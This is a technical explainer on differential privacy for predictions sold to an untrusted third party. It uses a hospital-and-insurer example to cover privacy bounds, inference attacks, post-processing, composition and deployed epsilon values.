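# Differential privacy and predictions released to untrusted third parties

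## Differential privacy and the people behind a prediction

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006, after several releases of supposedly anonymous data had revealed people's identities. In the best-known case, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the Massachusetts governor's record in hospital data on state employees. An agency had removed the names, but she identified him by matching ZIP code, birth date and sex against the public voter roll. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) describe the case in detail in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers. Google, Apple and Uber have since deployed differential privacy, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census.

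The computation can be as small as a count or as large as the training of a predictive model. Many organisations train models on personal records and then pass the predictions to outsiders, who may want to learn what they can about the people involved. The same invented example is used throughout. A hospital group trains a model under differential privacy, with ε = 1, on the records of 50,000 patients to estimate a person's risk of serious illness. It then sells scores on named people to an insurer. Ana is one of the 50,000 patients, so she is a contributor. Ben has never been a patient of the group. The insurer sends the details from his application form and gets a score, so he is a person scored. The insurer is the recipient, and nobody trusts it to respect privacy.

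### The definition

A differentially private computation, usually called a mechanism, is randomized, so two runs on the same data can give different results. The definition compares how likely each result is on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit. For the hospital, these are two versions of the patient file that differ in one row, and each row holds everything about one patient. A row may be blank, so a guess that Ana is missing from the file counts as a guess about her row.

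A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one person's data raises the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72. Since D and D′ can swap places, the same limit applies to how far a probability can fall. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices, and the inequality must hold for every possible patient file. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output would have the same distribution whatever the file contained, so privacy would be perfect, but the model would be useless because it could learn nothing from the data.

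Defining "neighbouring" datasets involves two choices. The first is how the datasets differ. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, distinguish replacing one record from adding or removing one. The Census Bureau had to use replacement because it had already published the exact population total. The second choice is the unit of protection. If the hospital had protected single admissions instead of whole patients, the bound for a patient with five admissions would be the fifth power of the factor e^ε, or about 148 at ε = 1.

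An ε-guarantee that fails with probability δ is easily confused with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but it is a different and stricter condition, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. Suppose a mechanism picks one of the 50,000 rows at random and publishes it. Changing Ana's row alters the probability of any outcome by at most 1 in 50,000, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00002, even though it exposes somebody every time. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) use this mechanism as a warning in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. Their theorem on what (ε, δ) guarantees requires δ to be below (1 − e^−ε)²/n, where n is the number of records. For the hospital, that limit is about 8 in a million. The arithmetic below takes δ = 0.

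### What the insurer can learn about Ana

Suppose the insurer has the other 49,999 rows and wants to know whether Ana's row records diabetes. It starts with a suspicion of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, its new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the output it saw if Ana's row records diabetes divided by the probability of that output if the row doesn't. Because the insurer knows every other row, these two cases correspond to neighbouring datasets, and the definition caps the ratio at e^ε, which is about 2.72 when ε = 1. The odds therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.67%. The probability also cannot fall below about 0.37%.

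A suspicion that starts at probability p can rise to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε). At ε = 1, a suspicion of 50% can reach 73%, and the largest increase in percentage points is from 38% to 62%. Kazan and colleagues prove the converse for δ = 0. If this ceiling and the matching floor hold for every dataset, every target and every starting suspicion that the target is in the data, the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy. The odds reading is therefore equivalent to the definition in this case. Protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that a suspicion of 10% can become 94%.

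This argument does not assume that the insurer behaves well. Dwork (2011) observes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that the analyst and the adversary are the same party in data analysis, whereas encryption can favour the intended reader over an eavesdropper. The definition therefore has to hold against whoever receives the output, whatever newspapers, purchased databases and computing power they have. Dwork gives the example of an insurer that consults the database before deciding whether to cover someone. The presence or absence of that person's data will not much affect their chances of coverage. If the insurer would refuse Ana with probability 2% when her row is blank, it refuses her with probability at most 5.4% when her row is included, everything else being equal. An untrusted recipient is therefore no objection to differential privacy, which was designed for hostile recipients.

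The bound on how much the insurer's opinion can change assumes that the insurer already knows all the other rows. It also holds for an insurer who knows less if people's records are independent of one another, but not in general, so Ted's claim that the bounds still hold for an attacker who knows less is too broad. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that has never heard of a link between smoking and lung disease. It reads a clinical study and raises the premium of a smoker called Alice. Its opinion of Alice may have changed by far more than e^ε allows, and it would have changed just as much had Alice stayed out of the study.

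No useful release of data can prevent this, so Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare what the recipient would conclude with and without the person's data in the input. Kifer and colleagues refine the comparison by imagining that the hospital replaces Ana's record with one drawn at random from what the insurer would expect of her, given everybody else's records. However much the insurer knew beforehand, and even if its beliefs were wrong, the probability it assigns to any fact in Ana's record after the release stays within a factor of e^ε of the probability it would have assigned had her record been replaced. This guarantee does not limit how much the insurer learns about Ana from the other 49,999 patients.

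### Whose data the guarantee covers

The definition covers changes to a row in the patient file, and Ben has no row. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as quantifying the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset", but Ben's information enters only later, as an input to the finished model. If the insurer changes the blood pressure on Ben's form from 120 to 180, his score may go from low to high. ε does not limit that change, and a good risk model should respond to such a large difference in blood pressure.

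In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) review two methods for private training and distinguish the training data from the inputs a model receives once it is in use. They write that the question "what can Big Brother infer about me?" applies when the model is in use and is outside the scope of both methods.

A system may also consult people's data when it makes a prediction. Suppose the hospital changes its product so that each score also takes account of how the twenty most similar current patients have fared. Some of them may have arrived after training ended, so the ε = 1 guarantee from training does not cover them and they need their own. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, define one for an interface that has access to a dataset and returns a value for each query. The interface is private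 if the whole exchange of queries and answers satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to that dataset, even when the recipient chooses each query based on earlier answers. This protects the people in the dataset, but not the person whose details make up the query.

One person can be in all of these positions. If Ana applies for insurance, she is scored too, and the details used to score her are as exposed as Ben's, while her row in the training file remains protected. A statement such as "our scores are differentially private" is therefore incomplete until the hospital specifies which data the guarantee covers.

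### Where the randomness goes

Ana has to trust the hospital group, which holds her raw record, trains the model, adds the noise and only then releases anything. This is the central or trusted-curator model, which NIST calls the most common threat model in differential privacy research. It limits what a recipient can infer from a release, but it does not secure the hospital's server, so a thief who breaks in gets all 50,000 records whatever the value of ε.

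In the local model, each person randomises their own data before handing it over, which protects them even from a hostile curator. The oldest technique is randomised response, which Ted explains with a survey on illegal drugs. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they tell the truth; if it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75% and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A single yes is weak evidence of drug use, but the surveyor can still estimate the overall rate. Out of 1,000 answers, about 500 are random, and about 250 of those are yes. If 400 people said yes, roughly 150 of the 500 truthful answers were yes, or 30%.

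Local randomisation reduces accuracy. Suppose the hospital wants only the number of diabetics among its 50,000 patients, at ε = 1. As trusted curator, it can add random noise once to the true count, with a typical error (standard deviation) of about 1.4 patients. If every patient instead flips their own answer with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%, the typical error of the estimate is about 215. A risk model with many inputs loses much more accuracy than a single count. Abadi and colleagues give this loss as the reason that shared mechanisms, run by someone who sees the raw data, remain attractive. Ana must trust the hospital if it acts as curator, but under local randomisation it would be one more untrusted recipient.

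### Learning about the training data from predictions alone

An ordinary model can reveal whose records it was trained on even if the hospital keeps it on its own computers and releases only its scores. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than other records, and the difference shows in their predictions. An insurer that has a copy of Ana's record can submit it and check whether the answer is more confident than such a record would normally get, which would suggest that the model was trained on it.

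This is membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Dwork and Feldman cite experiments in which Shokri and colleagues did this using only the prediction services of Amazon and Google, without seeing the models themselves. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If the hospital had trained its model only on cancer patients, anyone who learned that Ana's record was in the training data would also learn that she had been diagnosed with cancer.

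Differential privacy limits every such test, including those not yet invented. Kifer and colleagues give bounds under which a test at ε = 1 that wrongly flags 5% of outsiders can correctly flag at most 13.6% of contributors. Guessing would flag 5% of both. The hospital trained the model with differential privacy, so the limit holds however many scores the insurer buys, and would still hold if the insurer obtained the model. This is because computing a score uses only the model and Ben's form, without going back to the patient file. Such computation is called post-processing, and it does not weaken the guarantee.

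Attribute inference uses known facts about a person, together with a model or data release, to infer an unknown one. One of two quite different ways to do this is through membership inference, which Dwork and Feldman note can fill in the gaps of a partial record. If the insurer has all of Ana's record except the entry for diabetes, it can submit the record once with diabetes and once without, then test which version looks more like the model's training data. This attack relies on Ana's own row in that data, so ε limits how well it can work.

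Or the insurer can rely on a general pattern the model has learned. If the model has learned from 50,000 patients that a certain mix of age, weight and prescriptions usually goes with diabetes, its scores will reflect that pattern for anyone who fits the description, whether or not their data was used in training. Kifer and colleagues do not count this as a privacy breach, since the inference would be the same without the person's data. Others disagree, but neither side disputes that differential privacy allows the inference. If the hospital retrained with ε = 0.1 and the model stayed accurate, the insurer could still infer from Ben's score that he is probably diabetic.

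## Which computations keep the guarantee

By the post-processing theorem, the hospital's scores keep the model's ε = 1 guarantee. The theorem's condition is easy to violate by accident, and several common ways of improving a prediction service violate it.

### The theorem and its proof

Let M be the training procedure, which turns a patient file D into a model, and suppose M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Let g be any function that takes the model and returns something, such as Ben's score, a thousand scores or a chart. The theorem is that the combined procedure g(M(D)) satisfies differential privacy with the same ε and δ.

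Assume for now that g involves no randomness of its own. Fix two neighbouring files D and D′ and a set S of possible results. Let T be the set of all models that g turns into a result in S, which mathematicians call the preimage of S. The result falls in S exactly when the model falls in T, so these are two descriptions of one event, and

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

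The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy, which covers every set of models, applied to T. Suppose the insurer learns only whether Ben is "high risk", meaning a score above 0.7. Then T contains every model that would score Ben above 0.7. If training produces such a model with probability 10% when Ana's row records diabetes, it does so with probability between 3.7% and 27.2% when her row doesn't. The probability that the insurer sees "high risk" next to Ben's name has the same limits.

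Some functions use randomness of their own. A language model, for instance, usually picks its words partly at random. We can treat this randomness as an extra input R, drawn without reference to the patient file. For any fixed value of R, g is deterministic and the argument above applies, so the inequality holds for every value of R and still holds after averaging over them. Bailie (2025), in *Topics in Privacy, Data Privacy and Differential Privacy*, reaches the same result by bundling the random seed with the private output. The seed has the same distribution whatever the file contains, so including it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and g becomes a deterministic function of the pair.

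The coin tosses must also be independent of the noise the hospital added in training. If the hospital kept a log of that noise, a later program could subtract it and undo the protection, so the log is as sensitive as the patient file.

### Any number of scores, any number of recipients

A whole series of queries can count as a single g. The insurer asks for Ben's score, uses it to decide whom to ask about next, buys ten million more scores and pools them with those of a bank and a data broker. Once the recipients' strategies and coin tosses are fixed, the full record of questions and answers is a function of one model. Changing Ana's row therefore changes the probability of any record by a factor of at most 2.72, the same limit as for one score.

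*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) uses a query budget B, the number of predictions an owner may reveal before reaching the stated privacy limit. If the model was trained with differential privacy, B is infinite, and the owner can also publish the model's parameters. If the owner instead keeps an ordinary model and adds noise to each answer, B is finite.

The guarantee covers unlimited predictions only when they come from one trained model. When the hospital retrains on the same patients, it uses their data again and the privacy losses add up. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic composition rule for adding them, along with a refinement for long sequences of releases. Under the basic rule, twelve monthly models at ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 12. One patient's data could then change the probability of an outcome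 by a factor of up to about 163,000, which is hardly a limit.

### What the later step may use

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, say that post-processing is safe "provided that the original, non-privatized data remains inaccessible". If read literally, this condition is stricter than necessary, because the hospital may keep its patient file as long as g doesn't read it. The theorem in *DP-MIND* (2026), a method for answering questions about private documents, states more exactly that g may access the private input only through the private output.

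Anything else is allowed, and the insurer may even use its own copy of Ana's medical record. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, although reading the identical record in the hospital's file would. The proof compares D with D′ while g stays fixed. The insurer's copy stays the same when the hospital's file changes, so it is part of g. But a program that reads the hospital's file is one function when the file is D and another when it is D′. The preimage T then differs between the two sides, and the definition doesn't bound the probability of one set by the probability of a different set.

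A prediction f(θ, x) has two inputs: the trained model θ and the details x of the person scored. *Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025), which concerns privately adapting models that handle both images and text, describes computing a prediction for a new x as post-processing of θ. This is correct, so the guarantee still holds for contributors to the training data. It doesn't protect Ben, because his details go into f with no randomised step between them and the score. Given the model, if two versions of his form produce different scores, the insurer can tell them apart with certainty, so no finite ε holds for him.

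Some outputs carry much more of x than a score, which is a single number. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally while processing a prompt. Some services store or transmit these. Bell reconstructed 94% of the prompts word for word from the unprotected hidden states of GPT-2, an early, small language model. Private training adds noise to θ but not to the prompt, so the theorem does not protect against this reconstruction.

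If the insurer sends only Ana's name and the hospital fills in x from her row of the patient file, her score depends on that row through both θ and x, and ε limits only the dependence through θ. The other 49,999 patients have the same protection as before, since their rows affect her score only through θ. A guarantee that limits how much each person's data can affect everyone else's outputs, but not their own, is called joint differential privacy.

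### Steps that go back to people's records

The product that adjusts each score by how the twenty most similar patients have fared might report the share of them who fell seriously ill. If the insurer submits Ana's own details, her row will be among the closest matches. The answer is then, say, 35% if she fell ill and 30% if she didn't, so an insurer that knows the outcomes of the other nineteen can work out hers. Every patient whom the program might pick as a match loses protection in this way. The hospital could add noise to the share. One row can change it by at most 5 percentage points, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a typical size of about 7 points. Each answer would then add 1 to the patients' total ε.

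Retrieving raw text is the same mistake, and it can expose more. Suppose the hospital offers underwriters an assistant that searches patients' notes, pastes the most relevant passages into a prompt and has a language model write the answer. If the search returns Ana's note, the answer may contain her diagnosis, however small the ε used to train the language model. Everyone whose notes the assistant can search is exposed, whether or not they were contributors. To keep the guarantee, the private step has to come before the prompt. *DP-MIND* takes this approach when an outside company owns the language model. It aims to answer questions about a long private text without exposing the original to that model.

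Models that work on networks of people are designed to read the data again when they make predictions. In a graph neural network, each person is a node, and the model repeatedly combines a node's data with its neighbours' data (*Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, 2023). If the hospital linked relatives in this way and ran two rounds, Ben's score would depend on his sister's diagnosis and her husband's. Private training can't protect these relatives, who never applied for insurance, because, as *GAP* (2022) notes, graph data "is queried again at inference time".

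*GAP* addresses this by adding noise to the combined data of each node's neighbours, then training the final classifier on those noisy combinations without consulting the links again, so everything after the noisy step is post-processing with respect to the links. The choice of protected unit also matters. Protection for edges hides only whether Ben and his sister are linked, so covering everything about her requires protection for nodes.

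Recalibration can also reveal a patient's outcome, though less obviously. A model's scores often run too high or too low, and the usual correction is to group people by score and replace each group's scores with its actual rate of illness. Suppose that 40 patients scored above 0.7 and 13 of them fell ill, so the hospital reports 32.5% for anyone in that band. A month later it adds Ana, who also scored above 0.7, to the calibration file and updates the figure. The new rate is 14 out of 41, or 34.1%, if she fell ill, and 13 out of 41, or 31.7%, if she didn't. An insurer that has both figures and knows that Ana was the only patient added can tell whether she fell ill.

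Who is left without a guarantee depends on whose records the hospital used for the correction. If they came from patients outside the training file, the contributors keep their guarantee and the calibration patients have none. If the hospital recalibrated on its contributors' records, the contributors lose their guarantee. Adding noise to the counts would fix either case. Suppose training and correction each have ε = 1. If the two groups are separate, everyone has ε = 1, because no one's data are used in both steps. If the same patients are used for both, the total is ε = 2.

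Choosing a model's settings by trying them out on the raw data is a smaller, easily overlooked instance of the same thing. Van der Maaten and Hannun chose one of their settings by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest) and state that they ignore the resulting leakage for simplicity. A hospital would have to count this leakage, though ignoring it does little harm in a study of handwritten digits.

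For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added noise to all its counts, then restored the true values of certain figures, called invariants. These included each state's total population, which the law requires the Bureau to publish exactly as counted, and the number of housing units in the smallest census areas. The second step needs the raw data, so it isn't post-processing of the noisy counts. Bailie proves that the algorithm satisfies differential privacy only when comparing census files that agree on all the invariants.

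How much this matters depends on how many exact figures there are and how finely they divide the population. A state total reveals almost nothing about one resident, but Bailie notes that enough exact figures can nullify a guarantee completely. The hospital would face the same problem if it forced its scores to match the exact illness rate for every small clinic.

### Private examples in a prompt

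With in-context learning, a language model can make predictions without being trained on the hospital's patients. The hospital writes a prompt containing a few real discharge summaries, each labelled with what happened to the patient, and adds Ben's details at the end. The model continues the pattern and supplies a label for Ben. The summaries are now part of the input to every prediction, so the patients they describe lose protection. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can extract all or part of a prompt word for word. Deleting names is not a dependable fix, because a combination of other details may still identify someone.

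Their solution is to write synthetic examples under differential privacy and put those in the prompt instead. The method builds each synthetic text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. The program places each private example in a separate prompt, and for each prompt the language model returns a numerical score for every possible next token.
2. The program clips all the scores to a range from −c to c and averages them across the s private prompts.
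3. It averages the result again with the scores from a prompt that contains no private data. By the calculation of Bhusal and colleagues, one private example can now shift any token's score by at most c/2s.
4. It draws the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, appends it to the text and repeats.

Each token adds to the privacy loss, so long texts and large collections of them lead to a large loss. The loss stops growing once the texts are finished. The hospital can then use them in the prompt for every person it scores, because each prediction is post-processing of them. Bhusal and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that answers each query by a differentially private vote among the outputs from prompts with different private examples. With that method, the loss grows with every query, so the hospital would eventually have to stop answering.

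The synthetic texts need the formal guarantee. Generative models can memorise records and produce near-copies of them, so Ponomareva and colleagues call it a common and dangerous misconception that synthetic data are inherently private. A real summary left among the synthetic ones would also expose its patient in full. None of this protects Ben, because his details still go into the prompt unaltered.

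Synthetic records made under differential privacy can fix some of the other failures too. The hospital could recalibrate on them, test settings on them or let staff read them when a score looks wrong, all without further loss of privacy for the patients. These fixes would only be as good as the synthetic records, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that data which preserve general trends can still give wrong answers for a particular use. They also say it is more secure to release only the records and lock away or erase the model that generated them, because attackers then can't query the model.

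### Noise on a person's details and noise on an average

So far x has gone into the model unmodified. Suppose instead that Ben follows the local model of differential privacy and randomises his answers on his phone. His noisy form is then the private output, and by the post-processing theorem the guarantee extends to every later score, premium or resale that uses only that form. This protection holds against any number of models, including those trained without any privacy protection, though the noise makes their predictions less accurate.

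If Ben uses the coin method from the drug survey to answer whether he smokes, the ratio is 3. If the insurer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that he smokes, a "yes" raises it to 43%, and nothing computed from that answer alone can raise it further. This limit applies to one randomised answer. If Ben randomises ten yes-or-no answers in this way, the factors multiply, and the bound for the whole form is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000.

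He also has to keep the noisy answer and reuse it. If his phone tossed new coins for each of five requests from the insurer, five answers of "yes" would raise the insurer's suspicion from 20% to 98%. *Inference Privacy* (2024), which defines a guarantee for the input x, likewise warns that its own post-processing rule doesn't account for losses from several independent computations on the same input.

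Noise protects data only if the recipient never gets the original. In the running example, the insurer sends Ben's application form to the hospital, so it already has his true answers, and noise added by the hospital would not hide them.

A private average used as a feature serves a different purpose, although a hospital might describe both as "differentially private inputs". Suppose the hospital counts the diabetics among its patients in each postcode, adds noise to the counts and feeds the resulting rates into its model. In Ben's postcode, about 60 of its 400 patients are diabetic, a rate of 15%. Noise with a typical size of three patients moves that rate by less than one percentage point, so the feature stays useful while hiding whether any one of the 400 has diabetes. The noise protects those 400 people, and if their data was also used to train the model, the ε for the counts adds to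 the ε for training.

Ben isn't among them, because the hospital uses his true postcode to look up the 15%. If he lived where the rate was 5%, his score could be much lower, and no noise would hide the difference.

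## How strong the inherited guarantee is

Every score carries the same guarantee as the model that produced it, even if that guarantee is weak. If the hospital had trained with ε = 10 instead of ε = 1, the looser ε = 10 limit would apply to what the insurer can learn from Ana's row. Rounding the scores or selling only the words "high risk" would probably reveal less about Ana, but the post-processing theorem does not guarantee a smaller ε for doing so. Training determines the strength of the guarantee, which depends on ε, how much of a person's data ε covers, and how often the hospital trains on the same people.

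### The size of ε

The limit on the insurer's suspicion rises steeply with ε. If the insurer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana has diabetes, that estimate can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 7% at ε = 2 and 36% at ε = 4. At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000 and the limit is 99.55%.

Some mechanisms do leak that much. Suppose each patient's phone reports their diabetes status by randomised response at ε = 10. It gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 times, which satisfies the definition of differential privacy but is hardly different from publishing the truth. Another mechanism with ε = 10 may leak far less. An outsider who knows only ε can't tell which kind the hospital has.

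NIST's draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) calls ε ≤ 1 a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It adds that many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and that in experiments the larger values have not always given meaningful privacy. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (Lu and Sridharan, 2026) also reports deployed values of up to 20, and calls the guarantee at such values extremely weak.

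*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by Ted, collects the ε values that organisations have published. Google trained next-word models for its Gboard keyboard with ε between 0.69 and 10.61, depending on the language. Microsoft seems to use ε = 4 as its standard for private machine learning. For the 2020 census redistricting data, the published parameter converts to an ε of at most about 13.6, at δ = 10^−5. Most entries are undated, so they show what organisations have accepted at some point but are a poor guide to what they would choose in 2026.

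The Census Bureau can no longer choose an ε, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" from all statistics of the Bureau and of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (Desfontaines, listed as Ted, *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*). The order makes coarser categories the preferred alternative and suppression of figures a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) expects statistics to become less useful or fewer, protection to weaken, or both.

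*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained under differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. The model correctly answers 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answers 40%. This kind of loss of accuracy is the main reason organisations accept a larger ε.

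### Why known attacks fall short of the bound

The definition has to hold for the worst possible patient record and the most revealing output, even against a recipient who knows every other record. Lu and Sridharan consider such a recipient extremely improbable. They argue that a thief is more likely to break into one of several servers and get a fraction of the records, or to get all of them, which leaves nothing to protect. This argument is reasonable for a model trained on 50,000 people, but weaker where only a few records affect the answer, because the recipient then needs to know only those few.

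The quantity that ε limits, called the privacy loss, is the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule. It varies from one run to the next, so its average matters as well as its limit. Private training usually adds Gaussian noise, in which large values are rare but always possible. If the noise is sized to give an average loss of 0.1 when Ana has diabetes, the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.45. A loss one standard deviation above the average would raise the insurer's suspicion from 1% to only 1.7%.

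Gaussian noise puts no absolute maximum on privacy loss, so the ε that the hospital quotes depends on the δ it picks. For this mechanism, Near and Darais calculate ε = 1.45 at δ = 10^−2 and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10^−20. Kifer and colleagues describe an (ε, δ) pair as one point on a curve, and compare studying it alone to understanding an elephant from a single hair on its tail. They also note that pure differential privacy (δ = 0) can overstate the risk even against extremely powerful attackers.

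Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even allowing for small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared reproduced a detectable share. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but much weaker evidence against membership inference, which can succeed on faint differences in confidence without the model repeating anything. A later attack could also succeed where this one failed, so the gap between what attacks have achieved in practice and what the bound allows is somewhat reassuring at ε = 4 or 10, but it is no substitute for a smaller ε.

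### What ε covers

Suppose Ana has been admitted to hospital 20 times, each admission has its own row, and the hospital protects single rows at ε = 1. The factors multiply across her rows, so the bound for Ana as a person is ε = 20, a factor of about 485 million.

The hospital might instead train a language model on the notes from Ana's admissions. Training software commonly cuts and joins texts into sequences of a fixed length, and the guarantee may apply to a single sequence. Ana's bound then depends on how many sequences her notes appear in. The table assumes δ = 0.

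| What ε = 1 covers | Bound for Ana, with 20 records | A 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One person | ε = 1 | 2.7% |
| One text sequence, with her notes packed into 5 | ε = 5 | 60% |
| One record | ε = 20 | 99.99998% |

The relevant row of the table depends on which fact needs protecting. If the insurer wants to know whether one particular admission was for an overdose, and the patient's other 19 records don't mention it, protection per record is enough. Diabetes would probably appear in all 20 records, so protection per record would not be enough to hide it.

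Protecting the whole person reduces accuracy. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source privacy project, gives the example of taxi data in which one person may take up to ten trips. Protecting single trips takes a tenth of the noise needed to protect people. For patients with up to 20 admissions, the hospital would need 20 times the noise that protects a single admission. It could instead keep only four admissions per patient, chosen at random, and add four times the noise, but this would discard 16 of Ana's. Near and Darais recommend protecting the whole user by default and write that the choice of unit is in many ways more important than ε.

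VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. By the general rule for groups, a short document that appears in seven sequences has ε = 14, and δ grows to about 0.00002. For a person who appears in 20 sequences, the rule gives a δ above 1, which means no guarantee. A tighter analysis might recover some guarantee, but the stated ε ≤ 2 does not apply to each person whose name is on the web.

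Units of time cause similar confusion. These are some of the values that Ted lists, together with VaultGemma's:

| Deployment | ε | What ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia page views, since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity on one day |
| VaultGemma | 2 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Microsoft's suggested replies | 4 | Apparently one user's data over six months |
| Apple's discovery of new words | 16 | One user's data on one day |
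| LinkedIn's audience statistics | 34.9 | One user's data, for one month and one analyst |

Apple's ε of 16 per day adds up to 480 over a 30-day month. LinkedIn's limit applies to each analyst separately, so the combined limit for two marketers who pool their answers is 69.8. Ted warns against ranking organisations by such numbers. A process with ε = 0.2 per day protects a single day better than one with ε = 3 per month, but its total over 30 days is 6, so the monthly process gives stronger protection over that period.

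Leaving out the unit of privacy can mislead even specialists. Google shared mobility data with researchers at ε = 0.66. This guarantee covered whether a user made a trip between two particular areas in one week, but the resulting paper could give the impression that it covered the user's entire history. The researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out.

### Training again on the same people

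Illness rates and treatments change, so the hospital will want to retrain. Suppose it trains a new model on the same patients every week for a year, at ε = 0.1 each time.

Kazan and colleagues set out the rules for the total. Under basic composition, k releases with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) to (ε_k, δ_k) together have

ε = ε₁ + … + ε_k and δ = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

For 52 weekly models, ε is 5.2. Ana's loss gets that high only if every one of the 52 models counts against her as strongly as it can. This is very unlikely, because in some weeks the noise will point towards diabetes and in others away from it. Advanced composition makes use of this cancelling in exchange for a small added δ. For k releases at the same ε₀, with no δ of their own, the total is

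ε = k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers the average loss, which grows in proportion to k, and the second covers chance losses above that average, which grow only with the square root of k. At δ = 10^−6 the terms are 0.55 and 3.79, for a yearly total of about 4.34. A 1% suspicion can then rise to at most 44%, rather than 65%, except with a probability of at most one in a million. Kazan and colleagues also give an exact formula for identical releases, which lowers ε to 3.4 at the same δ.

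Plain addition sometimes gives a lower total than advanced composition, the square-root formula. Here, it does so for the first 34 weeks. For twelve monthly models at ε = 1 each, addition gives 12 and advanced composition gives about 39. Both are valid upper limits, so the hospital can quote the smaller.

Only models trained on a person's data count towards that person's total. A patient whose records entered the file ten weeks before the end of the year has a total of 1. But overlap between datasets is easy to miss. LinkedIn's monthly hiring reports each cover three months of data, so one job change appears in three reports. Ted therefore triples the published ε, from 4.8 to 14.4.

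If the hospital wants the ε values of all the models it trains in a year to add up to no more than 1, it can train weekly models at about ε = 0.02 each or quarterly models at ε = 0.25 each. With data from only 50,000 patients, the quarterly models would probably be more useful, even if they were sometimes three months out of date.

### What the total leaves out

The sum includes only what the hospital chose to count. Many organisations take a language model that someone else pretrained on public web text and fine-tune it privately on their own records. If Ana once wrote about her illness on a blog, the pretrained model may have memorised the post, and fine-tuning at ε = 1 doesn't remove it. The insurer might then get her diagnosis from the model even though the hospital added up the privacy loss correctly. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense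 of security, which is one reason they pretrained VaultGemma privately.

Even VaultGemma's privacy guarantee may not cover every step of its development. Its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, is the non-private one that other Gemma models use. To find good settings, Sinha and colleagues also did seven smaller training runs with different learning rates for each configuration they tried, and their description of the privacy accounting doesn't mention these runs. If the runs used the real data, the choice of settings leaks information that the ε ≤ 2 limit doesn't cover, though probably very little.

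Ted found gaps of this kind in several deployments. Facebook ran two private operations on its data about shared links without stating how much they added to ε. LinkedIn used a step that isn't private to prepare its report on in-demand skills, so no exact guarantee is possible. Some published values of ε are also wrong. A paper on sharing OhmConnect's electricity data used the wrong formula for the benefit of sampling and reported ε = 0.843. The right formula gives 4.72, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.3 to 112.

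The total also excludes other releases from the same patient file. If the hospital publishes exact illness rates for each clinic, the private model doesn't make publishing them any safer.

### What evaluators should check

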